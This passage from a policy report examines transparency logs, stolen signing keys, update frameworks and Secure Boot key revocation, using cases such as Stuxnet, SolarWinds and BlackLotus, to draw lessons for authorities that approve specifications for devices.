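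If a log has n witnesses, a device requires k signatures, and monitors require m, then the two groups of signers must share at least k + m − n witnesses. An honest witness will not sign two conflicting histories, so a split view succeeds only if every shared witness cheats. *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, a guide by the cryptography engineer Valsorda, gives the example of a device that requires three signatures out of ten. Monitors must then see at least eight to guarantee one shared witness. If one witness might be corrupt, they should see nine.

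The protection disappears if devices and monitors have no trusted witnesses in common. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds transparency logs, pointed out that the operator could then show each side a different tree. Governments could easily create this situation. If devices in China trusted only Chinese witnesses and American monitors trusted only American ones, an authority could sign a different history for each country. To prevent this, rival states would have to accept some of the same witnesses, including some they did not choose.

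Witnessing is still new. In 2026 Google offered witnesses for testing and staging but was still preparing one for production. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes IPng as being at the same stage. Transparency.dev counted 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small dedicated computers that custodians keep running. A single Google team operates the network, so the devices provide much weaker evidence than 15 independent organisations would.

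Certificate Transparency does not use witnesses, which are outside parties that check the log. A July 2026 version of the IETF draft would add them by building certificates from an inclusion proof, the CA's signature and the witnesses' signatures.

### Logs of software

Software resembles specifications more closely than website certificates do, because a publisher signs a file and many machines then act on it. In *Proposal*, Cox and Valsorda (2019) designed a log for Go, a programming language that Google created. The log records the name, version and hash of each public package. When a developer downloads a package, the Go software checks it against the log and rejects a mismatch, so an attacker cannot quietly give one developer a different version. By 15 February 2026, Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor*, an independent service, had verified all 50,138,204 entries.

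Software that checks a log can have soundness bugs, just as a proof checker can. OSV's *GO-2026-6179* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a malicious download server could forge part of Go's hash tree and deliver altered code that no reader of the log would see. Go's developers fixed the flaw in August 2026.

Sigstore is a free signing service for open-source software. A developer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes, and a log called Rekor records the signature. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesign that is cheaper to run. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, that version came out in October 2025 and witnessing was added in November. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, Sigstore starts a new log each year and freezes the old one, which keeps each log to a manageable size.

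Google began logging the system software for its Pixel phones in October 2021, according to The Hacker News' *Android Apps Get Public Verification* (2026). In *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, Google extended this to its own Android apps and some system components released after 1 May 2026. A signature shows where a program came from, whereas a log entry also shows that Google meant to release it. Google said it was working to include outside developers, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*. By November 2026 Google had sealed two older logs of system apps, which people can still read.

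One of those logs contains an internal test app that Google published by mistake, an error that Google's *Errata* dates to 4 December 2025. To its credit, Google left the embarrassing record in place, but only witnesses and independent copies can show that it has never presented a different log to somebody else. *Errata* therefore overstates the evidence when it presents the permanent entry as proof that nobody can rewrite the log.

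davek, in *Binaries Under Doormats*, a post by a co-author of Google's announcement, argues that logging makes secret updates infeasible, including ones that a court has secretly ordered. That seems too strong for Android as Google describes it. Users and researchers have to run Google's tools to discover an unlogged app, and few people targeted by a government will do so. A court could also order Google to log the altered app. Outsiders would then see its name, version and hash, but they would still need a copy to learn what it did.

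Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, comes closest to what a proof-checking device would need. Its servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Before sending a request, the phone obtains an attestation of the software each server is running. It then encrypts the request so that only servers whose software appears in Apple's public log can read it. Apple said it would release the logged software for inspection within 90 days, so a phone may trust software before any outsider has examined it. Apple also writes the phone software that makes the check. davek, who was promoting Google's approach, calls logging for cloud services without logging on the device "security theater", and a compromised phone could indeed skip the check.

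| Log | What an entry identifies | Who checks it | If the entry is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | A package version | The developer's Go software | The download fails |
| Sigstore | A signature on a file | Software that verifies the signature | Verification fails, if the software requires an entry |
| Google's Android apps | An app version | Anyone who runs Google's tools | The tools reveal it |
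| Private Cloud Compute | A server software release | The user's Apple device | The device withholds the request |

### A log for specifications

Valsorda considers the design of the entry the most important part of building a log. Readers need enough information to find the entries that concern them, but a permanent public record should not contain secrets. For a specification authority, an entry would need at least:

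- the hash of the specification and a link to its full text
- the hash of the proof checker that devices should use with it
- the class of devices it covers, with start and expiry dates
- the names of the people or bodies that approved it
- the earlier entry that it replaces or revokes, if there is one.

Revocations belong in the log because an authority could otherwise switch off one customer's machines without anyone else knowing. A log of signatures does not show which applicants the authority turned away or kept waiting, so the authority would also have to log every application, with its date and outcome.

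Some specifications could not be fully public. A rule for DNA synthesisers might include a list of dangerous sequences, which would be useful to the people the rule was meant to stop. The authority could log only the hash of such a specification and show the text to approved readers. Those readers could confirm that they had the same text as the devices, but fewer people would look for mistakes, and the authority might choose readers who were unlikely to complain.

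Finding people to read the log entries may be the hardest part, even when the specification is public. Google had an obvious reason to search for google.com, but no company owns the phrase "safe drone flight". Competing manufacturers, governments and insurers would each have some reason to read the entries, and the authority's founding agreement could also provide for paid independent reviewers. They would have perhaps a few dozen entries a year to review, far fewer than the certificates Cloudflare deals with, but each entry would need weeks of expert work. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often forget to check the entries because they assume that checking the log's operator was enough.

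A device with no network connection could still check that a specification is in the log. A technician would bring the new specification on a memory stick, together with the authority's signature, a checkpoint, an inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures. The device would already hold the public keys of the authority, the log and the witnesses. It would hash the specification, compute the tree's root from the inclusion proof and count the valid witness signatures. In a log with a thousand entries, the inclusion proof would take ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

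An offline device cannot tell whether the authority has since revoked the specification. As Valsorda notes, an inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log but not that it is the latest one on its subject. The device could refuse any checkpoint older than the last one it accepted, which would stop someone from reinstalling an old rule after a newer update. If it has a reliable clock, it could also reject witness signatures over a certain age. But a device that has received nothing since the revocation would still follow the old rule until it expires.

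Equipment that stays in use for decades will outlast many logs and witnesses. IPng promises to support its current test and staging witnesses until December 2029 and to change their keys every year. *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* (Boneff, January 2026) announced that Google would shut down its copies of old certificate logs because the Internet Archive now held them. Somebody must therefore be able to give devices new witness keys, but if the specification authority can do this alone, it can replace the witnesses with its allies.

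### Bad approvals and secret signatures

Logging does not prevent a bad signature. A device that demands an inclusion proof will still accept a harmful specification once the authority logs it and the witnesses sign the checkpoint. The google.com precertificate of 2015 was valid for one day, so an attacker with a real certificate of that kind could have finished the attack before a monitor reacted. Late detection is a more serious problem for a synthesiser than for a website, whose owner can replace the certificate, because nobody can recall a pathogen that has already been made. A waiting period between logging and use would give readers time to object, but it would also delay urgent repairs.

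Readers also have to judge the specification for themselves, because the hash tree can show that every device received the same text but not whether that text permits something dangerous. Publishing the specification may reveal a flaw to attackers as well as reviewers, and the authority needs a way to act on a reviewer's warning before the specification takes effect.

A log also cannot prove that nobody has used the signing key in secret. A thief or a compelled employee could sign a specification and never submit it to the log. Devices that require an inclusion proof would reject it, but older models that check only the signature would accept it. The log would expose the misuse only if investigators later found the signed file and saw that it had no entry.

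## Stolen signing keys and hijacked update channels

Attackers can make devices accept a harmful program by stealing a signing key, corrupting a program before its maker signs it, or posing as honest customers of a signing service. Storing the key more securely helps only against theft.

### Stuxnet and the driver certificates

Most researchers attribute Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged industrial equipment in Iran, to the United States and Israel. It included a driver, software that works deep inside the operating system, and Stuxnet's makers needed a trusted company's signature for Windows to load it without raising suspicion. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, they signed a driver on 25 January 2010 with a key belonging to Realtek, a Taiwanese chipmaker. The antivirus firm VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet on 17 June, and the CA VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July. The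 next day another security firm, ESET, found a Stuxnet driver signed with a key belonging to JMicron, another Taiwanese company. VeriSign revoked JMicron's certificate on 22 July.

Nobody has publicly established how the thieves got the keys. Both companies had offices in the same science park, which led some researchers to suspect a break-in or an insider. Neither company appears to have faced an official penalty.

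The cryptographer Peter Gutmann thought revoking the certificates was a mistake. In *A mighty fortress is our PKI, Part II*, Gutmann (2010) called such certificates "too widely-used to revoke". Realtek had signed vast numbers of genuine drivers with the same key, and he feared that some versions of Windows would refuse to load them. JMicron makes disk controllers, so a computer that rejected its driver might be unable to read its disk.

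The security company Kaspersky instead said in Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* that revoking the certificates would only stop the thieves from signing new drivers, and that drivers already signed would keep loading. Both the genuine drivers and Stuxnet's therefore kept working.

Expiry dates can be just as weak a safeguard. In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ stole files from the chipmaker Nvidia and published two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired years earlier, yet attackers soon used them to sign malicious programs that Windows would accept as drivers. Microsoft had tightened its driver rules in 2016 but made an exception for certificates issued before 29 July 2015, so that old hardware would keep working. Windows needed a separate blocklist to stop the malicious programs. Other hardware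 keys have leaked, including platform keys used to control how PCs start up.

A certification authority would have to decide in advance what expiry means. Expiry could end a device's permission to act under an old specification, or only prevent the authority from approving anything new with the old key. Windows mostly took the second approach for drivers, so after the Nvidia leak, attackers could use the company's expired certificates to sign malicious drivers that Windows would still load.

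### The Microsoft key

In 2023 a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to read other people's email. The key signed tokens, which are digital passes showing that a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its checking software meant the key also worked for business and government mailboxes. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the group could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

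The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023, at least a month after it began. The department had paid for a premium service that recorded access to mailboxes, and its analysts had written their own alert for those records. Most other victims had no such records. Microsoft invalidated the key in late June, which seems to have caused little disruption because its own systems were no longer supposed to be signing with it. Warning the victims was harder, since some mistook Microsoft's messages for spam.

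Microsoft considered 46 explanations for the theft and had not confirmed any of them when the review ended. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a software crash. It soon realised it had no evidence of such a file, but did not correct the statement until March 2024.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them altogether that year after the procedure caused a major outage. Staff got no automatic alerts about aging keys. A certification authority would also be tempted to put off replacing keys, because replacing one could stop thousands of devices on a known date, while leaving it in place would cause no visible trouble until somebody stole it.

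The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed Microsoft's security culture. The board could make recommendations but not punish anyone. Microsoft later tied part of its executives' pay to security. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service corrupted Orion without needing to steal the company's signing key. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the hackers altered the program while an automated system was building it, leaving the stored source code unchanged. They tested the method in October 2019. SolarWinds signed the harmful versions and released them as normal updates between March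 and June 2020.

At most 18,000 customers downloaded a harmful version of SolarWinds' Orion software, though news reports often gave that figure as the number of victims. About 33,000 customers used Orion, according to a company filing reported by Krebs on Security (2020). There is no exact figure for how many installed the update. Some customers never did, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the hackers could not reach it. SolarWinds estimated that the hackers used the update to break into fewer than 100 customers. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*. On either count, the hackers pursued fewer than 1% of the customers who had downloaded the update, which probably helped them stay hidden.

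GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) reports that the security firm FireEye, one of the victims, detected an intrusion in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that Orion was the source. The first harmful version of Orion had been out for about eight months. The US government had not noticed, although several of its agencies were among the victims.

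SolarWinds disclosed the attack on 13 December, but the certificate on the harmful versions remained valid until 8 March 2021. N-able's *Digital Certificate Revocation Date Change* (2020) records the postponement. SolarWinds had used the same certificate for dozens of other products, so the delay gave customers time to prepare. SolarWinds (2021) warned that operating systems would block new installations of all these products, and that security software might stop copies already running. Customers had to update or reinstall each product, including those with no sign of tampering, because they could not just replace the certificate. A separate certificate for each product would have made revocation much less disruptive.

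The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It dropped the case in November 2025 and cannot sue again over the same claims (SEC, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025).

A transparency log alone would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack. The company meant to release the updates, so it would have logged the harmful versions like any others.

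### Fox Tempest

Microsoft's Artifact Signing service issues certificates to software developers after checking their identities. From at least May 2025, a criminal group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest obtained certificates from the service, very likely with stolen American and Canadian identities, and sold signatures to other criminals. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that buyers paid thousands of dollars. Some spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, by disguising malicious files as the Microsoft Teams installer.

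Each certificate lasted only 72 hours, but the group could keep applying for new ones and created more than a thousand. Windows can also go on accepting a signed program after its certificate expires if a trusted timestamp shows that the program was signed before the expiry.

Microsoft had tracked the malware-signing group Fox Tempest since September 2025 and disrupted it in May 2026. Microsoft brought a civil case in a New York federal court, and the group lost its website and hundreds of virtual machines (Apostol, *Microsoft Disrupts Fox Tempest Malware-Signing-as-a-Service Operation Linked to Qilin, Akira, More*). Microsoft also revoked over a thousand certificates, which probably harmed few honest developers because the certificates belonged to fraudulent accounts.

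Microsoft was the issuer, the investigator and the plaintiff. No outside body appears to have published a review of its identity checks, or of its decisions in the eight months between first tracking the group and shutting it down. Investigators can have good reasons to watch criminals before acting, but people were exposed to ransomware in the meantime. A certification authority would need a rule about who may allow known misuse to continue, and for how long.

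| Case | Who noticed first | Time before anyone noticed | Time from then to revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet's Realtek driver | An antivirus firm | Nearly 5 months | 29 days |
| Storm-0558 | A customer, the State Department | At least a month | Under two weeks |
| SolarWinds | A customer, FireEye | About 8 months | Over 3 months |
| Fox Tempest | The issuer, Microsoft | About 4 months | Up to 8 months |

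Outsiders discovered the compromise in three of the four cases, so an authority should give device owners the records they need to spot misuse. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies stop charging extra for such records, keep a database of every token they issue, and reject any token not in it. A device makes much the same check when it requires proof that a specification is in a public log.

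### Dividing up the keys

A hardware security module, the kind of tamper-resistant device DigiNotar used, makes a key hard to copy but may not stop an intruder from using it to sign. An offline key is safer because it is kept on equipment with no network connection and used only for planned signings. Offline signing is too slow for daily work, so an authority also needs some online keys and should limit the damage an intruder could do with them.

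The Update Framework, an open design for software updates, does this by dividing the work among four roles. Its *Roles and metadata* explains that the root role's file lists the trusted keys for the other roles and the minimum number of signatures each of those roles needs.

| Role | What it signs | Usual storage |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys and thresholds for all the roles | Offline, with several keyholders |
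| Targets | The hashes of the files that devices may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | Often online |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest | Online |

Someone who steals the timestamp key cannot make a device install anything. The thief could hide new updates by repeatedly declaring an old snapshot to be the latest, but only until that snapshot expires. Without expiry dates, anyone who controlled a device's connection could keep sending it old files forever. The Update Framework does not prescribe how update systems handle errors, so a device whose files have expired could refuse new software and keep running what it has.

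The root role normally uses k-of-n approval. Suppose five organisations each hold one root key, and each has a 5% chance of having it stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least three keys is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. In practice the thefts are unlikely to be independent, because the same intruder might attack all five organisations, or all five might have bought the same faulty hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI laboratories, is designed for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and budgets of up to $1 billion. It would require two people to authorise critical operations involving the most sensitive models, but an attacker with those resources might be able to corrupt or rob several keyholders.

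The threshold also determines how many keyholders can block a change. With five keys and a threshold of three, three refusals or lost keys are enough to block one. Raising the threshold to four forces a thief to steal one more key, but it also lets any two keyholders stop an urgent repair. In general, with n keys and a threshold of k, any k keyholders can approve a change and any n − k + 1 can prevent one. Any k keyholders can also rewrite the list of keys and expel everyone else, so members who do not trust each other would need a legal agreement as well as a threshold.

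### Replacing a stolen root key

Suppose five organisations hold root keys A to E, and any three keys can approve a change. Devices have version 7 of the root file when someone steals key C.

1. The keyholders agree on a replacement, and the organisation that will hold it generates key F offline.
2. They draft version 8 of the root file. It lists A, B, D, E and F, keeps the threshold at three and sets a new expiry date.
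3. The holders of A, B and D sign it. The framework requires enough signatures under both the old list and the new one, and these three satisfy both.
4. The operator publishes version 8 and leaves the earlier versions online.
5. A device downloads version 8. It checks for three valid signatures from the old list and three from the new one, and confirms that the version number has risen by exactly one.
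6. The device saves version 8 and looks for version 9. When it finds nothing newer, it checks that version 8 has not expired and moves on to the timestamp, snapshot and targets files.

From then on, the device ignores signatures made with key C. A device that has been switched off since version 4 can catch up by working through versions 5, 6, 7 and 8 in order. Operators can also build in a review. For example, *fioctl keys tuf updates*, the manual for one company's device-management tool, lists separate steps for staging, reviewing, signing and applying a change.

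Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* summarizes the strategy as adding new keys faster than an attacker can compromise them. This works only if devices check for the new keys. In a GitHub discussion, Sigstore's developers acknowledged that one of their programs would not detect a replacement key until its saved timestamp file expired, even if the operator had replaced the key because it was stolen.

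Retired keys pose a further risk to equipment that lasts for decades. A thief who collects three of them could send a forged version 5 of the root file to a device still on version 4. The device would accept it because it hasn't received the later versions that dropped those keys. Keyholders therefore have to destroy retired keys, or guard them for as long as any device might still trust them. If the organisations lose three current keys, they cannot produce a valid new root file, and somebody has to repair every device another way.

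### Checking the build

Dividing up the keys would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the authorised signers would have approved the harmful update. Reproducible builds address that problem. A build is reproducible if anyone who runs it on the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Most builds are not, because the tools insert details such as the time or a folder name. Once developers remove these differences, several people can build the program on their own computers and compare hashes. If an intruder has altered one of the builds, its hash will not match the others.

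SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with separate login credentials and compares the results. An attacker would have to corrupt all three in the same way, but one company runs them all, so customers still have to take its word for the result. Outsiders could repeat the build only if they had the source code, which commercial software makers seldom share. Comparing builds also doesn't reveal harmful code that was already in the source or that was inserted by a compiler used for every build.

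Publishing the source should be easier for a certification authority, at least when the specification is not secret. In a system like Prezta, the authority could publish the rules and the compiler, and each keyholder could compile the program independently and sign only if the resulting machine code had the expected identifier. Three signatures would then mean that three keyholders had each checked the build. Without this step, all three might approve a file that the same corrupted computer sent them. But every keyholder would need competent technical staff, which may be difficult for a small government or a charity to provide.

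### What the UniSUF proof assumes

Researchers have also begun to prove properties of update systems mathematically. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) models UniSUF, a design for updating the many small computers in a car, using ProVerif, a tool that analyses cryptographic protocols automatically. The researchers work at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, and one of them also works at Volvo Cars and helped design UniSUF. In the model, an attacker controls all communication between the parts of the system and can intercept, change, insert and delay messages.

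Within that model, they proved that the keys and the software stay secret and that a car installs only software that matches a valid certificate and was not altered in transit. They also proved that an attacker cannot make the car return to an older version or carry out the steps in the wrong order. In the abstract, they say they also formally verified that every update eventually finishes, but in the body of the paper they explain that they argued for this property from the design and did not prove it mechanically. Their argument also assumes that every message arrives within a fixed time, so it does not cover an attacker who blocks the connection indefinitely.

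Hagen and colleagues assume that each car leaves the factory with a genuine root certificate, and count any certificate signed by the root as valid. The proof therefore assumes that the root keyholder is honest and competent. Somebody who stole the root key could certify malicious software, and a correctly working car would accept it as authentic. The car would also accept software that an intruder had corrupted before the supplier signed it, as happened at SolarWinds. The proof covers only a model of the design, so programmers could still make mistakes when they write the code for an actual car.

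Uptane is a version of The Update Framework for vehicles. Hagen and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis of it by Lorch and others, which considered attackers holding various combinations of stolen keys. The analysis found all five previously known weaknesses and six new ones, which the body responsible for the standard acknowledged. Another team found that an attacker could keep a car using Uptane on old software if the programmers had left out the expiry checks.

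## Secure Boot: replacing and revoking keys in PCs already sold

Designers of proof-checking hardware have to decide which rules the device will keep forever and which ones somebody can change later. PC makers have faced this choice since 2012 because of Secure Boot, which checks signatures on the software that starts a computer. Secure Boot is meant to stop bootkits, malware that runs before the operating system and can disable the defences that load after it and survive a reinstallation of Windows. Microsoft and the PC makers now have more than a decade of practice at changing Secure Boot's rules in machines that other people own.

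### Who can change what

A PC's firmware, the software built into its main circuit board, stores two kinds of key and two lists. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) explains how they work together.

| Item | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | Authorises changes to the set of key exchange keys | The PC's manufacturer |
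| Key exchange keys | Authorise changes to both lists | Microsoft, and often the manufacturer |
| Allowed list | Names the certificates and programs that the PC may start | Any holder of a key exchange key |
| Forbidden list | Names those it must refuse | Any holder of a key exchange key, in practice Microsoft |

When the PC starts, the firmware checks the boot loader, the first program it has to run. The firmware refuses the boot loader if the forbidden list covers it, even if the allowed list does too. An accepted boot loader then checks and starts the operating system. Any one holder of a key exchange key can forbid software that all the others want to run, because there is no k-of-n approval.

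### How Microsoft came to sign Linux

Microsoft's certificates got into nearly every PC through the terms of its Windows 8 logo programme. To display the logo, a manufacturer had to ship PCs with Secure Boot turned on and able to start Windows. Microsoft gave all manufacturers the same three certificates, one of which covers start-up software from other companies.

Red Hat's Fedora project paid $99 to use Microsoft's signing service rather than rely on an authority run by Linux developers or on a key of its own. Matthew Garrett, then a developer at Red Hat, explained in 2012 that running such an authority securely would cost millions of dollars, and that a key for Fedora alone would have required the cooperation of every manufacturer.

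Microsoft signs shim, a small boot loader into which each Linux distributor builds its own public key. Shim uses that key to check the distributor's other software, so the distributor can release updates without asking Microsoft to sign each one. Before Microsoft signs a new shim, volunteers, mostly from other Linux projects, review it in public. They rebuild it from source, look for known flaws and ask how the distributor protects its key.

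Other companies' start-up programs don't go through this public review. Microsoft signed one from Howyar, a recovery tool that would load any file, signed or not. The security firm ESET reported the tool in mid-2024, and Microsoft revoked it in January 2025.

Shim makes Linux distributors less dependent on Microsoft, but Microsoft still decides whether a new PC will start their software. In 2022 it required manufacturers of its "secured-core" PCs to turn off the certificate for other companies' software by default, so Linux would not start until the owner changed a setting.

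### BootHole and the full list

In July 2020 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the boot loader that most versions of Linux use. GRUB reads an unsigned settings file, which an attacker with administrator rights could edit to make GRUB run malicious code before the operating system started. Windows PCs were also at risk, because an attacker could install a vulnerable copy of GRUB and the firmware would accept its signature.

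Old copies of GRUB still had valid signatures after the fix, so Microsoft and the Linux distributors had to forbid them. According to shim's developers, this added three certificates and 150 hashes to the forbidden list, using about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that PCs typically have for it. Three incidents the size of BootHole would nearly fill the list. Each hash takes up 48 bytes, including a label for its owner, so even an empty list has room for fewer than 700.

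The repair also caused damage. Red Hat's first updates for BootHole left some customers' machines unable to start.

### BlackLotus and the slow revocation

From October 2022, a seller on criminal forums offered a bootkit called BlackLotus for $5,000. ESET confirmed in March 2023 that it could bypass Secure Boot on a fully updated Windows 11 PC. BlackLotus included an old copy of Microsoft's boot loader, which had a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. The firmware still accepted the flawed copies because Microsoft had not revoked them.

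There were too many vulnerable copies to list by hash. Microsoft decided to revoke the 2011 certificate behind all of them, which would also block every older installation disc and recovery drive. The order of the steps on each PC therefore matters:

1. Windows adds a replacement certificate, created in 2023, to the allowed list.
2. It installs a boot loader signed under the new certificate.
3. The owner updates any recovery drives and installation discs.
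4. Windows adds the 2011 certificate to the forbidden list.
5. It stores a minimum version number, so that the PC will refuse any later boot loader that turns out to be flawed.

A PC that reached step 4 without completing step 2 would not start. Reformatting the disk would not help, because the forbidden list is in the firmware.

Microsoft released the first version of this fix in May 2023 but left it turned off by default. It planned to enforce the revocation in early 2024, then postponed enforcement until January 2026 at the earliest. Owners who took no action remained vulnerable to the method for almost three years after ESET's report.

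Delaying revocation was probably reasonable for PCs. An attacker needs administrator rights to install BlackLotus, and most owners would never encounter it, whereas a hurried revocation could have disabled millions of working computers. The same delay would be much harder to defend for a DNA synthesiser if there were a known way to bypass its rules. An authority for such machines should rehearse revocation before they are sold, and make sure a device can return to a safe state if an update fails halfway.

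### Revoking by version number

After BootHole, Linux developers worked with Microsoft on a more compact revocation method called Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT). Each boot loader carries a signed label with its name and a generation number, and shim stores the lowest generation it will accept.

Suppose GRUB's developers find a serious flaw in generation 3. They release the repaired version as generation 4, and every distributor builds its own copy. A single entry, "grub,4", then makes shim refuse every distributor's generation 3 copies. Shims from before SBAT ignore the labels, so Microsoft still has to forbid those shims by hash or certificate.

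A certification authority could handle proof checkers in the same way, by telling devices to refuse any checker below version 12. The entry would stay small no matter how many manufacturers had built their own copies. But the authority would have to trust whoever assigns the version numbers, and it could stop every device at once by setting the minimum higher than any existing version.

Something like this happened by accident in August 2024. Microsoft sent Windows PCs a new set of SBAT minimums, intending to skip machines that also had Linux installed. It failed to recognise some of these machines, and Linux would no longer start on them. Microsoft did not release a full fix until May 2025.

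### PKfail

Secure Boot depends on each manufacturer keeping its platform key secret. In July 2024 the security firm Binarly reported that many manufacturers had used a test key instead of making their own. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies firmware to PC makers, included a sample platform key with "DO NOT TRUST" in its name, which manufacturers were supposed to replace before selling their products. Binarly found such test keys in almost 900 models from companies including Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Lenovo. The oldest affected firmware dated from 2012 and the newest from 2024.

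Somebody had also put the private half of one of these keys in a public code repository, with only a four-character password protecting it. An attacker with that key and administrator rights on an affected PC could authorise a new key exchange key, use it to add a certificate to the allowed list, and then run a bootkit while Secure Boot still appeared to be on.

Binarly later offered a free scanner and found test keys in about 8% of the roughly 10,000 firmware files people submitted. Those people may have already suspected a problem, so the share among all PCs could be lower. Manufacturers could replace the keys with a firmware update, but they often no longer release updates for older models.

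A simple search for the words "DO NOT TRUST" would have caught the problem at any time in those 12 years, but apparently nobody with the power to keep a PC off the market ran one. A certification authority that leaves key generation to manufacturers should inspect finished devices before approving a model.

### The 2011 certificates expire

All three certificates that Microsoft gave manufacturers expired in 2026. Microsoft split one of them in two, so that a PC can accept the start-up code on a graphics card, for example, without accepting other companies' boot loaders.

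| 2011 certificate | Expired | What it signs | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key exchange key | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | One 2023 certificate |
| Certificate for other companies | 27 June 2026 | Boot loaders such as shim, and start-up code on add-in cards | Two 2023 certificates, one for each purpose |
| Windows certificate | 19 October 2026 | Microsoft's boot loader | One 2023 certificate |

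Microsoft explained in *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) that a PC without the new certificates would still start normally and receive ordinary Windows updates after these dates, though some owners had feared that their PCs would stop working. Such a PC would no longer receive repairs to the Windows boot loader or additions to the forbidden list. As Eclypsium pointed out, Microsoft had used such additions against both BootHole and BlackLotus, so a PC without the new certificates would be vulnerable to the next flaw of that kind.

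PC firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature, partly because a PC's clock is easy to change. Expiry therefore stops new approvals but leaves old ones valid, as it does for Windows drivers. Owners can also install the new certificates after the old ones expire. At a question session held by Microsoft (2026), its employee Arden White said that the installation procedure would stay the same.

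Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than one billion devices were involved. According to Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026), almost all PCs shipped in 2025 already had the new certificates, as did many built since 2024. Microsoft sent the certificates to older PCs in stages through its monthly Windows updates. The first large group, models on which Microsoft was highly confident the change would work, got them in January 2026, according to a Microsoft chronology (2026).

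Microsoft could not replace its key exchange key alone, because only the holder of a PC's platform key can authorise a new one. Manufacturers had to sign Microsoft's replacement with their platform keys before Windows could install it. Some PCs also needed new firmware, which a manufacturer may offer only while it still supports the model. A PC can therefore miss the replacement because its manufacturer has closed, lost the platform key or stopped supporting the model.

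Microsoft's plan also provided no new certificates to PCs running Windows 10 or older unless their owners had enrolled in extended support. Organisations whose PCs did not send Microsoft enough diagnostic data had to test and install the certificates themselves. This mildly pressures organisations to accept monitoring in return for maintenance, and a certification authority could apply much heavier pressure.

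Mondoo's *CVE-2026-21265* describes a risk that firmware defects could make certificate updates fail or behave unpredictably. In July, Microsoft suspended the rollout on some Windows 11 PCs because of incompatible firmware, according to Clubic's *Microsoft reconnaît un problème avec les nouveaux certificats Secure Boot* (2026). *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026) reported that some older devices might never be able to install the new certificates.

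Maldonado (2026) confirmed in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that by 24 October all the 2011 certificates had expired and PCs without replacements were still starting. It is unclear how many PCs lack replacements. They work as well as before, so their owners have little reason to notice that the replacements are missing.

Another set of certificates will expire in May and June 2027. PCs use these to confirm that they have reached Microsoft's real update servers, and Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* tells owners to update their devices if they want to stay connected. Missing this change could be worse than missing the one in 2026, because a PC could lose the connection it needs to receive the fix.

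### Fixed rules and changeable rules

If nobody can change a rule in a device, no thief, court or future government can turn it against the device's owner, and the rule will outlast the authority that wrote it. But nobody can repair it either. In September 2019 a researcher using the name axi0mX published checkm8, a flaw in the read-only code that starts iPhones. It affected models from the 4S to the X, and Apple could not fix the phones it had already sold. An attacker did need to have the phone in hand to exploit the flaw.

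A rule that somebody can update has the opposite weakness, because whoever can repair it can also abuse it.

Both problems get worse the longer a device stays in service. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone finds a serious flaw in a fixed rule, the chance over 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The chance that somebody misuses an update key grows in the same way. The choice therefore depends less on how long the device will last than on which failure would do more harm and whether anyone could undo it.

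Designers can also combine the two. One option is a fixed core with changeable parameters. A drone's hardware might permanently contain a rule that limits its altitude, and let the authority set the limit anywhere between 50 and 120 metres. Even a thief with the authority's key could not send the drone to 1,000 metres or ground it completely. The range has to have a lower end as well as an upper one, since Microsoft's SBAT mistake stopped people's computers by changing only a few numbers. A flaw in the core would still be permanent. (A baseline ruleset, a minimum set of uses that nobody can revoke, follows similar reasoning.)

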